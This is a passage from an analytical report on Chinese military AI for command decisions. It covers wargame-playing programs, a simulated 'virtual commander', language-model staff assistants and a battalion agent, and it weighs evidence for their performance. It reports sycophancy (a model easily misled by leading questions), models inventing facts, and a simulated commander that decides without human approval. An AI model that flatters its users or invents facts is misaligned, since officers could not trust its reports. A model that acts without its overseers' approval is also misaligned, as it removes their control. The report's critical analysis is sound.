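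With γ = 1, late rewards count in full. If a frontal attack captures the bridge in 60% of games and loses five companies on average, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If crossing at the ford succeeds in 50% of games and loses two companies on average, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Training therefore favors the ford, although it captures the bridge less often. If the engineers cut the penalty from 0.1 to 0.02 per company lost, the frontal attack has the higher expected reward, 0.50 compared with 0.46.

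The program also needs an opponent for perhaps millions of games, more than any officer could play. In self-play, it plays against copies of itself, so the opponent improves along with it. Self-play can fail when strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A program might learn to beat scissors with rock, switch to paper to beat rock, and then lose to the scissors it used to beat. DeepMind met this problem with AlphaStar, its program for the video game *StarCraft II*. Hsieh explains that DeepMind's engineers kept old versions of AlphaStar as opponents so that it would still be able to beat them. By 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players.

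### Why wargames are harder than Go or StarCraft

Yin and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, compared wargames with games in which machines had already beaten leading human players. They identified six features that make a game hard for a learning program:

| Difficulty | Go | Texas hold'em | StarCraft | Wargames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
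| Long series of decisions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strategies that beat each other in a circle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Units that must cooperate | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal sides | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chance combined with costly mistakes | No | No | No | Yes |

A Go player averages about 150 decisions per game, while players of StarCraft and wargames make thousands. In longer games, the discount factor γ, which reduces the value of later rewards, can leave the final result with almost no influence on the opening moves. At γ = 0.99, a point won after 150 steps is worth 22% of its full value at the start of the game, but a point won after 1,000 steps is worth only 0.004%. Engineers can raise γ or add intermediate rewards, such as a small one for reaching a ford. Intermediate rewards speed up learning, but they also build the engineers' own ideas about good tactics into the program.

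The sides in StarCraft have different units, but the game's designers keep them roughly balanced. In the wargame scenarios that Yin and colleagues describe, red usually has weaker forces but better reconnaissance, such as loitering munitions, while blue has more tanks. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), an English-language survey, argues that self-play may work badly in such games because the two sides need very different strategies. If red wins only 5% of games early in training, a thousand games give red 50 wins to learn from and blue 950, so blue may improve faster and make red's wins even rarer.

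It is also unclear what the weaker side should learn. A Nash equilibrium strategy gives it the best result it can guarantee against a perfect opponent, but that result may still be defeat. Yin and colleagues suggest that the weaker side may need to find and exploit its opponent's mistakes instead, but a strategy that exploits one opponent's habits can fail badly against another.

Chance slows the program's learning. Wargame rules typically settle each attack with two dice, so the same attack may destroy a unit or have no effect. Suppose a good attack succeeds on a roll of 8 or more (42%) and a poor one on 9 or more (28%). If the program tries each once, there is a 16% chance that only the poor attack succeeds, making it look like the better choice. The program needs many more attempts to tell reliably which attack is better.

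A company destroyed in one of these wargames cannot be replaced, unlike a lost unit in StarCraft, and among professional players, losing a unit often means losing the game. Yin and colleagues knew of no published research that had solved the problems of unequal sides or of chance and serious mistakes. The journal received their review in June 2021 but published it in May 2023, so later programs may have made progress.

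### What the programs have achieved

China's national wargaming competitions have attracted dozens or even hundreds of teams a year since 2017, and most of their programs follow rules that people wrote. Yin and colleagues describe four named programs:

| Program | Developer | Method | Reported achievement or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaWar | Institute of Automation | Supervised learning and self-play | Passed a "Turing test" against professional players in 2020 |
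| Zidong Zhijian 2.0 (紫冬智剑) | Institute of Automation | Expert rules organized as an OODA loop | Adapts quickly to different scenarios |
| Weifeng 1.0 (微风) | Information Engineering University, a PLA school | Expert rules in a branching "behavior tree" | Has separate tactics for different scenarios |
| Poxiao Xingchen 2.0 (破晓星辰) | People's Armed Police officer academy | Expert rules, tuned by algorithms modeled on ants or wolves | Tuning is meant to make it more adaptable |

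A Turing test normally measures whether people can tell a machine from a human, so passing one suggests that AlphaWar plays like a person, but not that it beats the best players. Yin and colleagues report that some rule-based programs have reached professional level in particular scenarios. Such programs are also easier to explain and need little data, but they are often rigid and can't play much better than the people who wrote their rules.

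Reinforcement learning could in principle exceed human skill, but its published tests were often very small. In one study that Yin and colleagues reviewed, each side had a tank and an infantry fighting vehicle. In another, each side had two tanks. Neither study included unequal forces, one of the problems that make wargames special. Larger tests are expensive. AlphaStar's training used 50,400 conventional processors and hundreds of specialized AI chips, which few Chinese military laboratories could easily match.

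Combining rules with a trained network is a reasonable compromise. The rules can move the companies into position early on, when the program receives little feedback, and the network can take over once fighting starts. But the engineers then have to decide when to switch, and a network trained only on battles that follow the standard approach march may play badly if the march goes wrong.

Xianzhi (先知, "prophet") is another well-known program. Hsieh describes it as the dedicated AI for *Mozi: Future Commander*, a Chinese computer wargame much like the Western commercial game *Command: Modern Operations*. Xianzhi plays against teams of people and had reached version 2.0 by 2021. Its developers also entered a StarCraft competition for AI programs. Hsieh names Huarong Defense as the maker of *Mozi*, but that doesn't mean the company also wrote Xianzhi.

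*A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article by Chang in a Taiwanese navy journal, presents Xianzhi and the National University of Defense Technology's War Skull (战颅) as systems that drastically shorten the decision cycle and fill in missing parts of the battlefield picture. Chang believes this could defeat Taiwan's practice of protecting its forces by hiding them. The abstract shows that a Taiwanese author takes the two systems seriously, but it is weaker evidence of how well they play because it names no opponents and gives no scores.

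The openly identifiable work from CETC's 28th Institute is closer to simulation than to game playing. It includes parallel battlefield simulations and a rule-based commander for simulated air defense, the latter from the institute's Nanjing laboratory. In the institute's journal, Li Chunhong, Wu Zhu and Zhao Xiaodong (2024), of the PLA's Naval Command College, propose a way for several teams to build models for a simulation of joint operations. They tried it on a model of a naval blockade's effectiveness.

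Even a clear victory over human players can be weak evidence of a program's skill. If a program wins seven games out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so it could be much worse than its opponents or almost unbeatable. If it won 700 games out of 1,000, the interval would shrink to 67% to 73%, provided the games were independent and the conditions stayed the same. But human opponents learn between games, and a new scenario might favor the other side. A useful report of a match would therefore include the number of games, the scenario, the side the program played and the strength of its opponents.

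### The "AI commander"

The most famous Chinese wargaming program comes from the PLA National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. Its designers, Jia Chenxing, Ming Yuewei and Ge Chenglong, call it a virtual commander. *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia et al., 2025) describes a program that makes decisions for a joint campaign, in which several services fight together.

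According to their abstract, they built it because simulations of joint operations had no command entity capable of intelligent decisions. If the simulated enemy does something unexpected, somebody has to decide whether to change the plan. A senior officer could do this, but the PLA has few senior commanders, and they don't have time for repeated simulations. Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a rewritten newspaper report, gives this shortage as the reason for using a stand-in and says the PLA wants to test its plans for possible conflicts over places such as Taiwan and the South China Sea.

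The design follows naturalistic decision theory, which studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure. They usually recognize a situation as similar to one they have met before, recall what worked and look for a solution that is good enough, rather than comparing every option. The virtual commander likewise searches its memory for similar situations and quickly adapts what it finds. At the bridge, for example, it might retrieve a battle in which an enemy guarded one crossing heavily and left another almost open, then order the attack at the ford without scoring thousands of alternatives.

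The program's default personality is an experienced, calm strategist who avoids impulsive decisions, but the team can adjust this. Casawi uses two PLA generals to illustrate different command styles. Peng Dehuai took risks and relied on surprise in the Korean War, while Lin Biao was cautious and meticulous. These examples don't show that the team built a digital copy of either man. The team could imitate such styles more simply by changing how much risk the program accepts. On a bold setting, it might order an attack with a 55% chance of success, while on a cautious one it might wait for more reconnaissance until the chance reached 80%.

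Jia's team also limited the size of the program's knowledge base, so the program discards some of its stored knowledge when the memory is full. This makes much more sense in a stand-in for a human commander than in software meant to give the best possible advice, because a plan should work even if the commander's memory is imperfect.

The virtual commander has the highest authority in the simulation, and Casawi quotes the team as calling the top commander the "sole core decision-making entity for the overall operation". The program identifies threats, makes plans and changes them when the battle goes badly, without anyone approving its decisions. The simulation leaves out the commissar and the other officers who share in a real PLA commander's decisions, so a plan that does well in it might do badly when those officers need time to agree.

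Stephen Chen's South China Morning Post report, *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, made the project famous. Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces and that the program is strictly confined to the laboratory. He explains this by the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission can mobilize the PLA. The principle is a strong political reason to keep software out of supreme command, but it doesn't settle how much a program may decide on behalf of a commander whom the Party has appointed. Chen also notes that drones and robotic dogs are getting more freedom to move and fire.

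The virtual commander also stays in the laboratory for a more ordinary reason, which is that it was designed as part of a simulation. It gives orders to simulated units and would need connections to real sensors and headquarters before it could command real forces. The word "caged" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the team built a system ready for war and then confined it.

The evidence deserves some caution. BGR's *Chinese scientists create the first AI military commander* (2024) repeated the story in June 2024, but a public index dates the journal article to February 2025, so the journal probably released the paper online before assigning it to an issue. In January 2024, the South China Morning Post published another story about a paper in the same journal, *Command Control & Simulation*. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) accused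 the newspaper of completely misrepresenting that paper.

The abstract of the virtual commander paper supports the main points of Chen's story, including the removal of people from the simulation loop. It describes a definition, a framework and several models, but does not report whether the program won or lost any battles. Chen's claim that the program is "learning and growing fast" therefore has much weaker support than his account of its purpose.

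### Three uses of the same software

Playing the enemy in officer training is probably the use of a wargame program that least threatens human control. Kania (2019), in *Learning without Fighting*, connects the PLA's interest in AI wargames to its lack of combat experience, as it has not fought a war since its 1979 conflict with Vietnam. An officer who loses to the program can study the defeat and try again, and no order reaches a real unit. However, the officer may learn to beat the program rather than a real enemy. If the program always sends its reserves to the first place under attack, students will learn to start with a feint, which a real opponent might ignore.

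Testing plans requires many repetitions, so the games are often run without people. Hsieh's 2023 chapter on computer wargames distinguishes wargames that train people to make decisions from simulations that produce statistics about different plans and forces. Jia's virtual commander belongs with the simulations, and its "human out of the loop" describes the experiment rather than a war. Officers can still choose the plan afterwards, but their choice depends on how the virtual commander behaves. If the ford plan succeeds in 75% of games under a bold virtual commander and 55% under a cautious one, the real commander would need to see both figures, because the 65% average doesn't show that the plan works better under a bold commander.

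A program affects human control most when it helps during an operation. *Research on a rapid military decision-making framework for wargame* (Chen Jian, Zhao and Ji, 2024) describes a decision aid from the PLA's Naval Aviation University. The aid divides the battlefield into ground, sea and air grids and shows each unit's effects as a heat map. An algorithm then assigns tasks to units, and fast simulations improve the resulting options. The framework can evaluate a course of action before or during a wargame, but people play the game.

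A similar tool in a real headquarters could also leave the decision to the commander, but the commander would have less time to question its advice. If a network had learned from wargames, its advice would depend on the rewards used in those games, such as the penalty for losing a company.

Software can move easily between these uses. According to Hsieh, the maker of *Mozi* advertises it for evaluating plans, training commanders and studying an intelligent opposing force, and says it has customers in the defense industry and at military research units and academies. In November 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, which helps run the national wargaming competition, issued a design standard, *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system*. A common standard could make programs easier to reuse, so a program's original purpose may be a poor guide to how the PLA will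 use it later.

### Why winning a wargame may not help in a war

Skill in a game can plausibly carry over to real command. *Intelligent Technology of Command and Control System in the RTS Perspective* (Wu, Zhang and Rong, 2018) finds similarities between decisions in real-time strategy games and command at the higher levels of war. Both involve planning under uncertainty and reasoning about space and time. Armies have also trained people with wargames for two centuries, even though the games were much cruder than real battles.

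People bring outside knowledge to a game, however, while a program that learns only by playing is limited to what the simulator contains. Suppose the simulator has no mines, and the ford plan succeeds in 80% of games and the frontal attack in 65%. The program learns to choose the ford. In reality, there is a 30% chance that the ford is mined, and mines would cut the plan's success rate to 20%. Its true success rate is therefore 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, slightly lower than that of the frontal attack. More games in the same simulator would only make the program choose the ford more consistently.

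Engineers can add mines to a wargame once they think of them, but they can't think of everything. Yin and colleagues mention damaged bridges, bad weather, falling morale and unexpected reinforcements as events that can upset a strategy, and they found little research on how programs cope with them. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) also lists changing scenarios and objectives among the features of wargames that matter for AI. For example, a brigade might be ordered to stop at the river because a ceasefire is near, but a program rewarded only for capturing the bridge would score stopping as a failure.

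The objective suits war poorly because it is an average. Suppose one plan always earns 0.3 points, while another earns 1 point 65% of the time and loses 1 point 35% of the time. Both average 0.3, so the program treats them as equal. A commander with only one brigade might reasonably refuse the gamble. Hsieh considers the lack of a human sense of risk avoidance a major obstacle to using current AI in war, along with the shortage of suitable data. Engineers can penalize risky plans, but someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is normally the commander's job.

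A real enemy will also look for the program's weaknesses. Chang fears that Chinese systems could find Taiwan's hidden forces, but also recommends feeding them false data and luring them into mistakes. A program trained only against copies of itself may never have encountered these tactics. It might be very good at predicting where a rational enemy would hide a missile launcher and still mistake a plywood decoy for a real one.

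A defeat in simulation can be more useful than a victory. If a plan fails because the fuel trucks can't reach the ford in time, a staff officer can check the distance and road conditions. A 90% win rate gives the officer nothing that specific to check, and it may come from an error in the simulator.

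## Language models as staff assistants

Scoring formulas, search programs and wargames work only after somebody has turned the battle into numbers or fixed categories. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, accepts ordinary sentences. This helps with the problem that worried Deep Green's director, which was getting software to understand a plan that a commander explains aloud. According to Defense One (2025), researchers at the PLA's National Defense University consider such models pivotal to military operations, partly because the models can process large amounts of data quickly.

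### What the model does

A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word. It gives each candidate word a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σ e^(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of word i, and the "temperature" T sets how much chance affects the choice. Suppose the model has to finish the sentence "The main force should cross at the ...", and the only candidates are "ford", with a score of 2.5, and "bridge", with a score of 1 (these figures are again invented). The model picks "ford" 82% of the time at T = 1 and 95% of the time at T = 0.5. The same question can therefore produce different plans, and the formula does not check facts on the ground, such as whether the ford is mined.

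In a headquarters, the model's simplest job is to look things up. An officer might ask, "Which companies can reach the ford in 90 minutes and still have half their fuel?" The model receives the question with a description of the database and writes a query:

`SELECT name FROM companies WHERE minutes_to_ford <= 90 AND fuel_percent >= 50`

The database runs the query and returns six names, which the model puts into a sentence. But the query is wrong because it checks the fuel each company has now instead of the fuel it will have on arrival. A company with 55% that burns ten percentage points on the way will arrive with 45%. An officer can't notice the mistake without seeing the query and being able to read it.

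The model can also summarize forty patrol reports or draft an order in the required format. For work that needs exact calculation, such as planning a route, it can call a specialized program and pass on the result.

### The design by Qiu and colleagues

Qiu and colleagues start from a data middle platform (数据中台), a shared layer between a headquarters' databases and the programs that use them, which saves engineers from connecting every program to every database separately. Chinese internet companies popularized the idea, and the paper cites a book on Alibaba's use of big data. According to the abstract, such platforms still did too little to speed up command decisions. The team therefore adds a language model specialized in command, has it work with other models, and builds four applications on top.

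The 2026 paper is probably not CETC work. Its co-authors Qiu Xinyuan, Cui Xiaolong and Zhang Min also wrote a 2024 paper together, which lists all three at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police in Xi'an. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary internal security force separate from the PLA. Another co-author of the 2026 paper, Chen Honghua, has a different employer.

To specialize the model, the team probably used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), since Qiu and colleagues cite several works on it. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small correction:

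W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's large tables of numbers, and B and A are two much smaller tables that engineers train on military text. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% of that total. This makes it practical to train on a few processors. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a paper they cite by Biderman and colleagues, describes the disadvantage. The model picks up less of the new subject, though it keeps more of its general knowledge.

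The model's sample answer on forming a resolve reads well and mostly matches PLA practice, but two of its steps are flawed. The fourth, determining the resolve, only restates the question, and the fifth, executing the resolve, belongs after the resolve has been formed. The answer could help a cadet study for an exam, but it doesn't show whether the model could choose between crossing a river at a bridge and at a ford.

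The team demonstrates the design on a task platform, and the abstract calls it effective without giving a score. The comparison with older methods is more informative because it includes the weaknesses of the new ones:

| Application | Older method | Gain from the language model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning reports into standard event records | Neural networks trained on labeled examples | Handles many kinds of source | May invent facts |
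| Building a knowledge graph | Rules and statistical models | Mostly automatic, adapts to new subjects | Heavy computing, redundant or contradictory entries |
| Drafting decision schemes | Staff write them by hand | Several drafts quickly, in a standard format | May invent facts, drafts may be hard to carry out |
| Plotting forces on a map | Preset rules and manual editing | Less manual work, simpler rules | Heavy computing, needs separate mapping software |

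The third application comes closest to the commander's decision, and the paper acknowledges that the model's drafts may not be practical. The standard format could make this worse by making flaws harder to notice. The model will fill in every heading even if, for example, the fuel trucks can't reach the ford, whereas a staff officer's unfinished plan usually has visible gaps.

Qiu and colleagues also cite *Principle and typical implementation of foundation model-based intelligent aided decision making systems*, which Zhang Hongguang, Yang Lin and others published in the *Journal of Command and Control* in 2024. The reference lists no employer, so the paper can't be attributed to CETC. Its Chinese title uses the ordinary term for a decision aid (辅助决策), which suggests that the model is meant to support a human decision, but it isn't clear from the title how much of the decision would be left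 to the human.

### A virtual staff officer

*Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the Xi'an university's earlier system in much more detail. The commander talks to "Aiwu", an animated virtual staff officer. Software converts the speech to text, and a language model picks out the elements of the task, such as the people and places involved. A person must confirm these elements before the system calls a series of smaller models, for example to plan routes, and adds exact data on the enemy, friendly forces and terrain. The language model then writes up the results as a judgement of the situation and a recommendation, which the commander can rate so that the system improves.

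The confirmation is well timed because an officer can correct the model's misreading of an order, such as missing the word "intact" in an order to capture a bridge, before other programs use it. But this check can't catch errors the model makes later, when it writes the report.

In the published test, which concerned an earthquake, the system had to find nearby rescue forces, work out their routes and write a plan for the march. It used public information and military information that excluded sensitive details. The team says performance broadly met expectations, but reports no score and no comparison with human planners. It also concedes that the training data were scarce and of poor quality.

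Cui Xiaolong and colleagues tested six language models before choosing one. They rated all six as usable for picking out the elements of a task, but the models' plans as good enough only "for reference". They considered the results of every model hard to explain except those of GLM-4, a large Chinese model. However, they could reach GLM-4 only over the internet, so it couldn't be used on a closed military network. Direct military questions to the online models could also trigger safety blocks. The team chose GLM-6B, which is small enough to run on two graphics cards, and relied on the smaller models and databases to make its results easier to explain.

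The team says GLM-6B has a weak memory and is easily misled by leading questions. A commander who asks why the ford is the best place to cross may just get a list of reasons for the ford. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the *PLA Daily* has also raised this danger. Newer models are far more capable, so GLM-6B's particular failings are a poor guide to what a Chinese headquarters could run in 2026.

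### The battalion-level agent

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a more ambitious program from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, an agent for battalion headquarters that combines a language model with live battlefield data. Its main purpose is to identify the missing information the commander most needs. The underlying paper, by Huang Bo and others, appeared in *Command Control & Simulation* on 12 March, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026).

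American officers call this a commander's critical information requirement, which the US defines as "elements of information the commander identifies as being critical to timely decision making" (quoted in NDU Press, 2024). These requirements cover enemy and friendly forces. At the bridge, they might include the location of the enemy's reserves and whether the guns have enough ammunition to support the crossing. Many successful American commanders consider it their own job to identify these requirements, so an agent that proposes them takes over some work that commanders have wanted to keep.

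The researchers tested the agent in a simulated amphibious assault. As troops and armor pushed inland from the beach, the agent detected a moving enemy armored battalion. It compared this with military doctrine and found that the headquarters had no information on the enemy's reserves, which could be waiting in ambush. It then recommended sending reconnaissance units to find the reserves, according to the Romanian news site Digi24.

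La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) instead reports that the agent assigned the reconnaissance units itself, which would make it more than a decision aid. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, like Digi24, says the agent made a recommendation, which fits better with the agent's reported purpose of assisting commanders. But such retellings draw largely on the same newspaper story, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence.

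### Tested or fielded?

The evidence supports the claim that the agent was tested in simulation, but doesn't establish that any PLA battalion uses it. The claim that it has been deployed seems to come from the South China Morning Post. The paper's story *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, as copied by 1001rss, says the Chinese military has "reportedly deployed" the agent. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* describes the same system as being in testing.

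The confusion may come from CW Pakistan's headline, which refers to China deploying the system. The article itself attributes a narrower claim to the paper, that the researchers had embedded the agent in a command information platform "capable of supporting battalion-level operations". A platform in a university laboratory could fit that description. None of these accounts names a unit that received the agent or an exercise in which troops used it, and all the performance figures come from the simulation.

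The newspaper's disputed January 2024 story, about another paper in the same journal, is a reason for caution. It described PLA researchers connecting a military AI to commercial language models, and iHLS's *China's New AI Model Predicts Movements on the Battlefield* repeated the claim that the process was fully automated. Pekingnology examined the journal article and found that the researchers had typed prompts into commercial models by hand, like any other user, and recorded the answers. The 2026 story may still be accurate, but the word "deployed" needs checking against the original paper.

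Purchase records would be better evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals, but they date from 2023 and 2024, before Huang's paper came out.

### What five experts can show

The agent's opponents were five military experts with an average of 12 years' service and experience in researching amphibious warfare. The accounts don't establish that any of them had commanded a battalion, so saying the agent "outperformed human commanders" overstates the result.

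The strength of this evidence depends on the design of the test, and press accounts suggest different designs. The Defense Post writes that the agent decided 43% faster than the commanders, while Digi24 writes that it let the command team act 43% faster than before. If the agent and the five experts each completed the scenario once, the agent had a one in six chance (17%) of being fastest even if all six were equally good. If each expert completed it both with and without the agent, the chance of all five being faster with it was one in 32 (3%) if the agent made no difference. Five faster experts would therefore be much stronger evidence, as long as practice on the first attempt didn't explain the gain.

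The size of the gain is also uncertain because only five experts took part. Suppose they saved 20%, 35%, 43%, 52% and 65% of their time. The average would be 43%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 64%. The phrase "43% faster" is also ambiguous. If a decision used to take ten minutes, it might now take 5.7 minutes (43% less time) or 7 minutes (43% more decisions per hour). DonanımHaber reports that the decision cycle became 43% shorter, which implies 5.7 minutes. La República separately reports that the response time in critical situations fell by almost half.

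Adding experts would narrow these ranges, but the tests would still cover only one kind of operation. The agent's training covers coastal fighting, and the researchers haven't tested it in cities or mountains. The accounts also don't report whether the faster decisions won the simulated battle, so the gain in speed doesn't show that the decisions were better.

The agent kept a "recall" of more than 90% when jamming disrupted communications. Several reports treat this as a kind of memory, but recall is also a technical term for the share of relevant items that a program finds:

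recall = relevant items found / all relevant items

precision = relevant items found / all items flagged

The Defense Post reported that the agent was over 90% accurate at identifying relevant information, which is closer to this technical meaning. If a battle raises 20 critical questions and the agent finds 18, its recall is 90%. But if it flagged 90 questions to find those 18, its precision is only 20%, and the commander has to read through 72 irrelevant ones. A report of the test needs to give both figures and identify what the agent missed, since one of the two missed questions might be about the reserves.

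The researchers acknowledge a "cold start" problem. If a commander is new or has no recorded decisions, the agent has no baseline to work from. Shopping websites have the same difficulty with new customers, and a common remedy is to borrow from other people's records:

estimate = (n × own rate + k × average rate) / (n + k)

Suppose a commander asked about enemy reserves in four of five past exercises, other commanders ask half the time on average, and k, the weight given to that average, is 20. The estimate is then (5 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.5) / 25, or 56%. A new commander has no past exercises, so n is zero and the estimate is the average of 50%. The agent could start work with this estimate, but its advice would be suited to a typical commander rather than the one it serves. In war, this problem could arise when an officer takes over from a commander who has just been killed.

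Even with a long record, an agent that learns from a commander's past decisions may repeat the commander's oversights. If the commander never asks about reserves, the agent may give that question a low priority, although this commander needs the reminder most.

### Patents from the defense industry

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a patent application that a state-owned defense-industry research institute filed in December 2024. The institute proposed training a military language model on intelligence from open sources, human agents, intercepted signals, imagery and maps, and technical analysis. According to the application, the model could then support every phase of intelligence work and improve decisions during operations. Haver's description of the institute would fit one of CETC's, but also many others.

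Training alone wouldn't give a commander a current picture, because a model that finished training last month has no information from this morning's patrols. Haver reports that a *PLA Daily* article of August 2024 made a similar objection. It compared large models to encyclopedias and argued that they can't replace up-to-date intelligence. The institute's model would therefore also need a live feed of reports. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science have also pointed to the difficulty of using state secrets for training. A model trained on an agent's secret report might repeat the contents to an officer not cleared to read it.

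The PLA's patent applications include narrower tools for extracting events from text and processing the results, similar to the first use Qiu and colleagues describe. Haver did not test whether any of the methods work, and warns that organizations that develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

### Easier to use, harder to check

A language model is much easier for a commander to use than earlier decision aids. Nobody has to learn a formal vocabulary, fill in a table of scores or write a rule for every situation. An officer can ask follow-up questions during a battle, and the model can process a patrol report that fits no template. It can also identify something nobody thought to enter, such as the missing reserves in the amphibious test.

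A language model's work is harder to check than the scoring formula for the two attack plans. An officer could look up the formula's weight on speed and see that the recommendation changed at about 0.57, but a language model has billions of numbers, none of them labeled "speed". It also writes just as fluently when it is wrong. War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, warns that such models aren't guaranteed to be accurate and can't reliably tell official doctrine from commentary on it. These are serious weaknesses in an agent that compares events with doctrine.

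Invented claims in a language model's summary are easier to find than omissions. Suppose a model condenses forty reports, each of which takes two minutes to read, into five claims. An officer can check all five against their sources in about ten minutes and will probably notice an invented one. To find out what the summary left out, the officer has to read all forty reports, which takes 80 minutes, so the model saves no time.

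An answer can score well on automatic tests despite a serious error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, thought that existing models invented too much for direct use in military intelligence. The team, from two civilian universities and the Academy of Military Science, tuned Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records to make ChatBIT. ChatBIT beat a similar model on measures such as ROUGE-1, which counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "two enemy companies hold the bridge" and the model writes "two enemy companies left the bridge", the answer scores 83% because five of its six words match, even though the mistake could lose the battle.

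Chinese military researchers know about these risks. Sun Yazhou and colleagues, whom Haver places at the Academy of Military Science, examined ChatGPT-like tools in *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control* (2024). They concluded that the tools could greatly improve the intelligence available to commanders, but that the tools' limitations could have catastrophic consequences.

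A reasonable compromise is to let the language model handle the language and leave the calculations to programs that officers can inspect. Aiwu works roughly this way. *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for software players, combining a language model with behavior trees, search and reinforcement learning. An officer could still check the route planner's distances or the scoring formula's weights, but would also have to confirm that the language model had passed on the right task.

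## Which decisions are left to the commander

Chinese researchers have published designs in which software does some of the work at every step of the command process, from sorting the first reports to controlling the battle. They write much less about which decisions are left to the commander. Their abstracts mostly describe the software and mention the commander briefly or not at all, so readers often have to infer the commander's role from the design. These inferences can be wrong, because an abstract may omit a confirmation step that the program has, and a paper with "human-machine" in its title may describe a system that leaves the human very little to do.

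*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li Zhe and colleagues, 2025), a review, sorts decisions into human-led, machine-led and collaborative ones according to the task. It covers medicine and driving as well as military uses, so its scheme is a general one, not a PLA rule. In the attack on the bridge, the commander might choose the ford personally, let a program allocate the radio frequencies, and work with the program on a response to the mines.

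### From assessing to adjusting

The table shows how the published designs from CETC, PLA universities and other Chinese institutions tend to divide the work.

| Task | Software's part | People's part | Evidence for the people's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the situation | Matches reports, scores threats, infers intent, finds gaps | Question the picture, send out reconnaissance | Mostly implied |
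| Generating options | Drafts plans, searches for new ones, tests them | Set the mission, the constraints and the weights | Sometimes explicit |
| Choosing | Ranks plans and recommends one | Accept, correct or reject it | Often explicit |
| Ordering | Drafts orders and starts the next step | Authorize the order | Rarely discussed |
| Adjusting during execution | Detects changes and reassigns tasks | Intervene or take over | Varies with the design |

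Software has the most freedom when assessing the situation. The 28th Institute's 2018 method for parallel simulation chooses a model for each enemy unit and changes it during the simulation, apparently without waiting for an officer. The battalion agent from the National University of Defense Technology also identifies gaps in the headquarters' information. In the simulated landing, it recommended reconnaissance within seconds, a step that normally takes minutes of heated debate, according to Digi24.

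The sample answer from Qiu and colleagues' language model describes a more traditional role for the commander, who personally analyzes the enemy and judges the threat. But the system around the model turns reports into event records and drafts decision schemes, so the commander would be analyzing material that software had already sorted. The system's design is better evidence of how such a headquarters would work than the model's answer is.

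When software generates options, people keep control mainly through what they enter at the start. In the Aiwu system, a person confirms the elements of the task before the other programs run. In the scoring methods that Jiao and colleagues review, the people who supply the criteria and weights may be engineers rather than the commander.

The papers most often mention a person when describing how a plan is chosen. *Electronic Sand Table Decision System* (2025) describes software for moving aircraft around an aircraft carrier's deck. The software recommends a plan, and several commanders examine it in mixed reality, which overlays computer images on the real world. They then correct the plan together, using their intuition and experience.

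In a simulation of deck work, the routes that commanders corrected with the help of a display were only 2.77% shorter on average than those of current machine methods, but they passed through 76.25% fewer parking and service positions and were 58.18% smoother. This is an argument for keeping people in the process because they improve the result, and it may persuade engineers more than an appeal to responsibility. However, the abstract doesn't separate the commanders' contribution from the display's, and deck crews usually have more time than a brigade under fire.

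The virtual commander that Chen reported on is an exception, since it chooses plans without anyone's approval, but it commands only simulated forces.

Few papers treat giving orders as a separate decision. The workflow engine that Yang and colleagues propose starts each step automatically, so an officer's approval at the beginning might cover detecting a target, choosing a weapon and carrying out the strike. Their abstract leaves unclear whether the officer must also approve the strike itself, which would make the system much closer to ordinary practice.

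Automatic orders could also remove the check that subordinates provide. When a PLA commander briefs subordinates as a group, a company commander can point out that the trucks won't fit on the forest road. Subordinates who simply receive the order on their screens don't have that opportunity, even if the commander has approved every word.

During execution, control may pass back and forth between the commander and a program. *A hierarchical human-machine-collaborative decision-making method for carrier-based aircraft flight planning* describes a program that decides the order in which aircraft take off, land and receive fuel and other services. It learns through reinforcement learning, takes feedback from a commander and uses a "dynamic switching function" to shift decisions between itself and the commander. In simulations of an American Nimitz-class carrier, the program cut total servicing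 time by an average of 20.9% and waiting time by 31.2% compared with baseline algorithms.

The abstract doesn't explain what triggers the switch, though the trigger determines the commander's role. One simple rule, which may differ from the paper's, would give a decision to the commander if:

(p_c − p_m) × V > c × t

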